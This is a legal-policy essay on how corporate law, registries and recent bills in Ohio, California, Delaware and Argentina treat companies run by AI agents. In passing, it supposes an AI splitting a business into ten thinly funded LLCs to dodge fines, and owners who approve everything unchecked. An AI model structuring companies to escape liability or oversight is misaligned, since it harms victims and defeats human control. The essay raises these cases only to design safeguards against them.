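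Courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Arbel and colleagues rely heavily on this doctrine because they want A-corp owners to have limited liability by default, so that an owner would normally lose only what she had invested. A court could make her pay more if she gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with her own or used it to hide a fraud. She could also be liable for her own conduct, for example if she ordered the wrongdoing or negligently created the AI that caused it.

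*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, shows the limits of this approach. A taxi ran over a pedestrian, who alleged that the man behind the taxi company owned shares in ten companies with two cabs each. Each cab apparently had only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The state's highest court would not let the pedestrian pursue the shareholder personally on the claims as first written. It treated his personal liability as a separate question from whether the companies were really one business that should pay together.

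An AI could do with ten LLCs what the taxi owner did openly, and the court did not hold him liable merely because his companies had little capital. Judges may be less lenient toward software that can form a company in fifteen minutes, and Arbel and colleagues want them to be. But courts pierce the corporate veil after the harm, one lawsuit at a time, and their decisions depend on how the owner behaved. A clear rule that companies under common control must pay each other's fines would make it harder for an AI to gamble on how a court will rule.

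Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as a matter of fairness, since punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody. They also see it as an incentive to use A-corps. This incentive would matter less once registration was compulsory, and they say they would accept more owner liability if experience showed a need for it. Making the owner pay even when she did nothing wrong could still be useful, because it would give her a reason to buy insurance or choose a safer model.

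### What a register would have to record

Hoel and Aguirre reach different conclusions from Arbel and colleagues, but both groups propose a register that links AI agents to identifiable people, and both rely on outside pressure to make agents use it. Hoel and Aguirre would apply that pressure through banks. Arbel and colleagues would apply it through access to US markets and computing power, partly to deal with AI-run companies that move to lenient countries. But Hoel and Aguirre want a person with real control, while the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose needs only a human owner and leaves management to AIs.

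Registration can make an AI's conduct traceable while shielding the people behind it. In the ten-company example, the regulator could use a perfect register to identify the guilty company's owner. The expected payment would still be $20,000, because limited liability protects the owner and the other nine companies. Better records would matter only if the law used them to decide who pays.

The most useful feature of an AI register would be a reliable link between companies that have the same person or AI behind them. Without it, regulators and courts cannot treat ten such companies as one business. The UK's personal code for company directors and owners partly provides this link, but an AI register would also need to link companies through the agents that run them, because the same software could manage ten companies with different nominal owners. As the twins in the story by Arbel and colleagues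 illustrate, if AIs with shared goals run separate A-corps, the law has to penalise them together for the penalty to be effective.

Every chain of ownership would also have to end with a real person. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes an identity system that keeps an entity dormant unless its chain of control ends in a human or an accountable fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act for others). Two LLCs that own only each other would fail that test, although a state could register both through ordinary filings. The register would have to verify the person as well. Arbel and colleagues suggest that state registries could take on A-corps fairly easily, but Ohio doesn't ask who owns an LLC, and a registry that accepted any name without checking it would help victims very little.

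Victims also need access to the register's contents. The A-corp proposal calls for public recording of changes in ownership, but it also compares the credentials to a credit card, which a shop can validate without learning more about the customer. Investigators could get the owner's name later. That seems a fair compromise for routine purchases, as long as someone harmed by an A-corp can get the name in time to freeze its assets before the AI moves them.

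An identified owner may still have no real influence over the company, and neither proposal has a good way to detect this. A register could record whether the owner has a working key that can stop the AI and when she last refused one of its requests, which would be more informative than her identity. Occasional refusals would not prove that she was in control, but 40,000 approvals in a row would justify an inspection.

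## What legislators are doing about companies run by AI

Software can take control of an Ohio or Delaware LLC without any official having considered whether it should. Legislators have started to respond, and their laws and bills differ most in who decides, before registration, whether an AI may run a particular company. Most US bans on AI personhood don't address this. A bill in Ohio would bar AI from running any company. Delaware's draft would have a committee decide case by case, while Argentina's bill seems to leave the decision to the company's founders.

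### States that deny AI legal personhood

At least four states, including Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, have passed laws against treating an AI as a legal person.

| State | Law | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | House Bill 720 (2022) | Denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 (2023) | Excludes the same things from the state's general definition of "person" |
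| Utah | House Bill 249 (2024) | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, bodies of water and other things |

These lists also include animals and the natural environment, so legislators were probably thinking about campaigns for the rights of nature at least as much as about AI.

Utah's law comes closest to regulating a registry, because it binds government bodies and a company registrar works for one. But a registrar who accepts the papers of an LLC that software will run is recognising the LLC as a legal person, not the software. All three laws stop an AI from holding rights itself, which company registries weren't offering, and none of them affects companies that an AI controls.

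Another objection is that a ban could leave victims with nobody to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". John Nay runs Norm Ai, which builds law and regulation into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

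Their point is strongest when an agent has its own crypto wallet and its deployer is anonymous. A victim could not sue the agent itself, and a ban on AI personhood would preserve that barrier. But offering the agent a legal identity would not help much, because a deployer who hides from victims is unlikely to register it voluntarily. If the deployer is known, the victim can sue her directly, and she may well have more money than the agent.

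### Ohio's bill against AI managers

Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further than the personhood bans. It would bar an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in a similar role, and would void any such appointment (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill would also bar an AI from owning property, and would attribute any assets associated with the AI to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

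The bill would not change the information the registry receives. Suppose a founder files Ohio's usual LLC form and names an AI as manager in her operating agreement, which she does not file. The Secretary of State's office would register the company as before. The AI's appointment would be void, but the company would exist, and the AI could keep running it until somebody sued.

She could also name herself as manager and approve whatever the AI proposes. The bill could hardly prohibit taking advice from software, since most businesses already do. Bayern's technique is a harder case because the operating agreement gives the program no title and only requires the company to follow its output. A court might treat that as a "similar role" or as an ordinary contract term.

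The liability rules would probably matter more than the ban on AI managers. They make the user or owner of an AI responsible for the harm it causes, even when someone misuses it. Developers and manufacturers could also be liable for defects. A victim could pursue a parent company or key stakeholder by showing that someone had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, or had used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability.

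That rule targets schemes in which an AI splits a business into ten companies and lets one of them break the law. But the victim would have to prove the lack of capital was intentional. If the AI chose the structure and the owner approved it without reading it, it is unclear whose intention would count.

Representative Claggett introduced the bill on 23 September 2025. It had not advanced when Strohacker's analysis came out that October, and it does not appear to have become law since. Ohio's current General Assembly ends at the end of 2026, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

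### California's rule about blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, bars defendants from blaming an AI for acting on its own. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another person shares the blame.

Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026 as an experiment, shows how this might work. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). If Luna ordered a dangerous toy and a child got hurt, the business behind the shop could not escape liability by saying that Luna had acted alone.

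AB 316 is less useful if that business is an LLC with hardly any money. The child's parents could also sue the AI's developer, or the LLC's owner if they can show that she used the AI herself. But AB 316 doesn't change the owner's limited liability or affect whether the LLC can register.

### How Delaware came to draft a new kind of company

Delaware first asked whether an AI could form a company. In 2025 its legislature passed House Joint Resolution 7, and the state's AI commission set up a subcommittee to plan a "regulatory sandbox" (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). A sandbox is a temporary programme in which regulators let selected firms try something new under supervision, often with some rules relaxed.

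At a commission meeting that summer, Patibanda-Sanchez said an AI probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's procedures, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Those procedures may involve less human scrutiny than she thought. Nine years earlier, LoPucki had registered a Delaware corporation with no board of directors, and the state raised no objection.

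In April 2026 the billionaire investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a US state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox, Spotlight Delaware reports. The resulting draft bill, dated 2 June, is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the sandbox and a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

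### Who would get into the sandbox

Only organisations formed under Delaware law could apply, so an individual would need a company first. The applicant would describe the business it wanted an AI agent to run, the risks to customers and outsiders, and how it would wind the business down if the test ended early. The applicant would also disclose past convictions, lawsuits and regulatory proceedings involving the organisation or its key staff, and would have to swear that it had the technical ability to terminate the agent.

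The Secretary of State, or someone she designates, would review the application within 10 business days and make a recommendation. A committee with ten voting members would then decide, normally within 30 days of the filing, and approval would take six votes. The Secretary would chair the committee and appoint two of the other members. The Attorney General, the state's Chief Justice and the chair of the AI commission would also have votes, and the Governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience.

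The committee would have to decide whether the applicant understood its own project and had a good enough plan to test, monitor and terminate it. No registry in the cases of Manfred, DABUS or *Suryast* carried out a substantive examination like this before accepting an AI.

The test has a gap, though. The committee must consider whether the plan protects "counterparties", which the draft defines as organisations that do business with the AIC. The application has to describe risks to everyone else, but the required finding doesn't mention them. The draft also allows the AIC to be tested only with counterparties. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell to a supermarket chain but not to its shoppers. That would reduce the danger to consumers, but it wouldn't protect pedestrians from being hit by the AIC's delivery van.

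An applicant could ask for exemptions from Delaware laws, regulations and licensing requirements. The agency responsible for each rule could veto the exemption. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply, and victims could still sue for damages.

### What the registry would check

After approval, the applicant would file a certificate of formation like any other founder. The certificate would give the AIC's name, member, registered office and agent, and purpose, and would state that an AI agent manages it. The Secretary would have to file the certificate once she received the fee, unless something failed to conform to the law or to her own rules. Delaware's registry would therefore still conduct a formal examination, and the committee would make any judgement about the AI beforehand.

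An AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, who would sign the certificate under penalty of perjury. In the sandbox, the member would always be an organisation, so somebody would have to sign for it. The draft lets an agent do so if the filing affirms the agent's authority, but does not expressly require the agent to be human. The AIC would have to give its registered agent the name and contact details of a human representative of the member.

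The draft would prevent AICs from using either of Bayern's techniques. An AIC that lost its only member would dissolve, and its operating agreement could not change that. One AIC also could not own another. But an AIC's member could be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the state doesn't check who controls those. A program that already ran an LLC could apply through it, and the committee would have to spot this from the application.

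Every AIC would have "Artificial Intelligence Company", "AIC" or "A.I.C." in its name, so a supplier could tell from an invoice that an AI was running the business, but the register would not show which AI. The certificate can contain nothing beyond the required items, and the description of the agent's structure, abilities and training would go in the operating agreement, which the member would not have to file. The member could retrain the agent without amending that agreement, as long as the description stayed accurate. The committee might approve a cautious system and find two years later that a very different one was running the company.

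Registered agents would face stricter rules than usual. Each would have to represent more than 50 other businesses and staff a Delaware office during working hours. The agent would also have instructions for reaching both the member's representative and the AI. A victim would at least know where to deliver a lawsuit, which is often hard to find out when a company exists only on paper.

### Intent, capital and the owner's liability

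Because an AI's intent is hard to prove, the draft presumes that an AI agent intended its own acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent can work out from its training. Prosecutors would not need to search millions of pages of logs for proof of intent, though the AIC could probably try to rebut these presumptions. The agent would also have to document each action in a signed record.

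The member would have to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other requirements, the AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it would need at least that minimum in cash. In return, the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts just because it owned the company. The protection would not cover fraud or wilful lawbreaking. The member would also lose the protection by allowing business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

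The draft seems to contradict itself about what happens after a large loss. One section requires the member to contribute whatever is needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and another lets creditors enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC with $150,000 and no debts receives a $1 million fine. It would need more than $1.1 million to be adequately capitalised again, so the member would have to add at least $950,000. On this reading, the owner pays the shortfall, as in the arrangement that restored deterrence in the ten-company example.

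Yet the draft also provides that the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who principally drafted it, told Spotlight Delaware that it was meant to protect owners as any LLC does, so he probably didn't intend the member to pay the whole fine. If legislators leave both provisions in, a judge will have to decide how much of a deterrent the AIC provides.

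Critics mostly see the draft as a shield from liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found the protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that Delaware wants to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

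Hoffman's remark points to a more basic weakness, which is that the draft does not stop software from running an ordinary Delaware LLC. An LLC already gives its owner limited liability without a committee, a capital minimum or a revealing name. An AIC offers exemptions from other rules and more protection against claims that it was merely its owner's agent or instrument, and a well-funded company might apply for those benefits. But a founder who wants to avoid scrutiny has good reason to choose the LLC, so the committee would mostly see the applicants who worry regulators least.

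### Secrecy and what happens after the trial

Applications and reports to the committee would not be public records. Quinn calls this exemption from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act the draft's main transparency problem. Other government agencies and grand juries could get the records, and the committee would have to publish a final report. The public could look up an AIC's name, owner and stated purpose, but not the risks the owner described in its application.

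The draft keeps much more confidential than the trade secrets companies have a fair claim to protect, and it rules out court review of the committee's decisions. A journalist could not read the application that persuaded the committee, and a competitor could not challenge the approval. The Department of State has set a poor example so far by declining to tell WHYY whether it is paying Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, or what agreements the two have.

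Removing a bad AIC would be much quicker than expunging *Suryast*. If the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, she could suspend the owner from the sandbox at once and order the AIC dissolved. The owner could appeal only to the committee she chairs. This would give one official a lot of power, but correcting the register would not depend on a volunteer paying for a lawsuit.

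The sandbox would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that if the tests go well, she wants to move the AIC "out of the sandbox" and into ordinary state law. She also said a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the admissions committee, so she has a reason to want many admissions.

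The draft puts the sandbox and the AIC in separate chapters, so legislators could make one permanent without the other after the trial. If they kept only the AIC chapter, the committee would disappear, leaving only the registry's check of the form, and individuals could form AICs too. Legislators would have authorised this recognition by knowingly approving companies run by AI, but nobody would have considered whether a particular AI should run a particular company.

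None of this is law yet. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly by 19 November 2026. WHYY reports that legislators are expected to consider it after they return in January, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee in Congress, asked Governor Meyer for documents about the plan. Comer warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI.

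### Argentina's companies without shareholders

Argentina's government sent Congress a more permissive bill in May 2026, as part of a replacement for its 1972 companies law. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The company could own assets and sign contracts, and it would not need human shareholders. An Argentine founder could therefore start a company with no owners, whereas Bayern's founder in the United States has to form a company and then find a legal way to leave it.

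The bill still requires people in other roles. Even its most autonomous company form, which resembles a DAO, needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Companies subject to money-laundering rules would need a human compliance officer. According to legal commentary that The Next Web cites, a director who configures or supervises the AI would remain answerable for what the AI does.

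The promoter's liability gives creditors less protection than it first seems to. If it covers only obligations incurred when the company was formed, the company alone might be liable for a debt the AI ran up three years later. A creditor could then look for a director who had supervised the AI, but a company designed to run itself may not have one.

The Next Web's account covers who must be responsible for the company but not what the registry would verify. Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026) reports that the reform would expand digital procedures and reduce state intervention in how companies organise themselves. This suggests that the registry would check whether the form names a promoter and a representative, but not whether the AI is fit to run a company. Alejandro Ramírez, the inspector general of justice, was one of the officials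 who presented the bill to senators, according to the Senado de la Nación's *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*. His office registers companies in Buenos Aires, so the registry seems to support the change.

President Javier Milei hopes to attract AI businesses that would rather not have a human board. He also argues that a legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would deal with a named company instead of hidden software. Patibanda-Sanchez makes much the same argument for Delaware, where it is stronger because the draft would also require capital and a way to switch the AI off.

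The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that removing the accountable human from a company's decisions creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari pointed out that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", referring to the city the Dutch built on Jayakarta's ruins. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Harari, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

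Harari's argument about liability is stronger than his example. The Dutch East India Company had human directors and shareholders, and they did not prevent the destruction of Jayakarta. The company's governor was months away by sea from the directors who could have stopped him. The story is a better warning about agents that nobody can supervise in time, and that warning would apply equally to a company whose human owner never checks what her AI is doing.

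Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it in the Senate on 24 June, saying he saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). The bill then stalled until the governing party revived it in committee on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). It was still in committee later that month, when specialists gave senators conflicting opinions on it (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026).

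### One agent-run company under five sets of rules

Aineko, the Ohio LLC that the agent Manfred is said to have formed, is a good test case. The table is based on the assumptions that a human owns Aineko, that Manfred filed the papers and manages the business, and that each law or bill was in force where the company registered.

| Law or bill | Who decides beforehand that an AI may run the company? | What happens to Aineko |
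| --- | --- | --- |
| Personhood bans | Nobody | It registers as usual, because the LLC is the legal person |
| Ohio's HB 469 | The legislature, which says no in every case | It registers, but Manfred's appointment as manager is void |
| California's AB 316 | Nobody | It registers, but cannot blame Manfred in court |
| Delaware's draft | A committee, if the owner applies | It needs approval to become an AIC, but none to register as an ordinary LLC |
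| Argentina's bill | Apparently the founder | It registers if it names the required people, and needs no owner |

None of these rules would clearly have stopped Aineko from registering. Only Ohio's bill would have denied Manfred the manager's role, and the state would have found out about Manfred only from a lawsuit or ClawBank's own publicity. The bill could also have harmed people who dealt with the company in good faith. If Manfred was never validly its manager, Aineko might try to escape a contract by arguing that nobody with authority had signed it. The law on electronic agents should defeat that argument in most cases, but the other side would have to pay a lawyer to contest it.

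A state could take a more direct approach by asking every new LLC, on its registration form, whether an AI will make its management decisions and which human can overrule it. The state could then send the companies that answer yes to a committee like Delaware's. Founders could lie, but the lie would be on record in a signed document. Delaware's draft would require a similar statement that an AI manages the company, but only from founders who choose to form an AIC.

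### When a strict state meets a permissive one

Suppose Delaware adopts the AIC, Ohio passes HB 469, and an AIC opens a warehouse in Columbus. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Ohio's courts would normally let Delaware law decide who may manage a Delaware company. But the Ohio bill would void the appointment of an AI in any "legal entity", and its summary does not limit this to companies formed in Ohio. A judge would have to choose between the doctrine and the ban, and the company could operate for years before anyone brought the question to court.

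Ohio would be in a stronger position if a robot in the warehouse injured someone. Delaware's draft applies Delaware law to an AIC's liability for such injuries unless the usual rules for choosing between states' laws require otherwise, and those rules often favour the state where the injury happened. An Ohio court could therefore hold the AIC liable under Ohio law. Holding its owner liable would be harder because the draft says only Delaware law governs the owner's liability, even though the Ohio bill says corporate protections cannot be used to evade responsibility for harm from AI.

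A permissive jurisdiction can therefore weaken another state's rules about who runs a company more than that state's rules about who pays for harm. A law like AB 316 is probably more useful than a personhood ban to a state that expects AI-run companies to come from elsewhere.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez use this competition to argue against prohibition. If the United States doesn't let companies run by AI operate under supervision, they say, the activity will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Some of it probably would. But supervision could also drive founders away. Argentina's bill would give those who dislike Delaware's committee and capital minimum somewhere else to go, which would put pressure on Delaware to loosen its rules.

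Delaware's draft would let the committee make agreements with other states or countries and recognise organisations authorised there as participants in the sandbox. If the committee accepted Argentine companies without examining them itself, Delaware would be relying on an authorisation that no Argentine official had decided to grant.

Congress could stop American states from undercutting one another's rules by setting a national minimum, such as requiring a human with real power to overrule the AI. It could apply the same minimum to foreign companies that want to trade or open bank accounts in the United States, though it could not change Argentina's company law.
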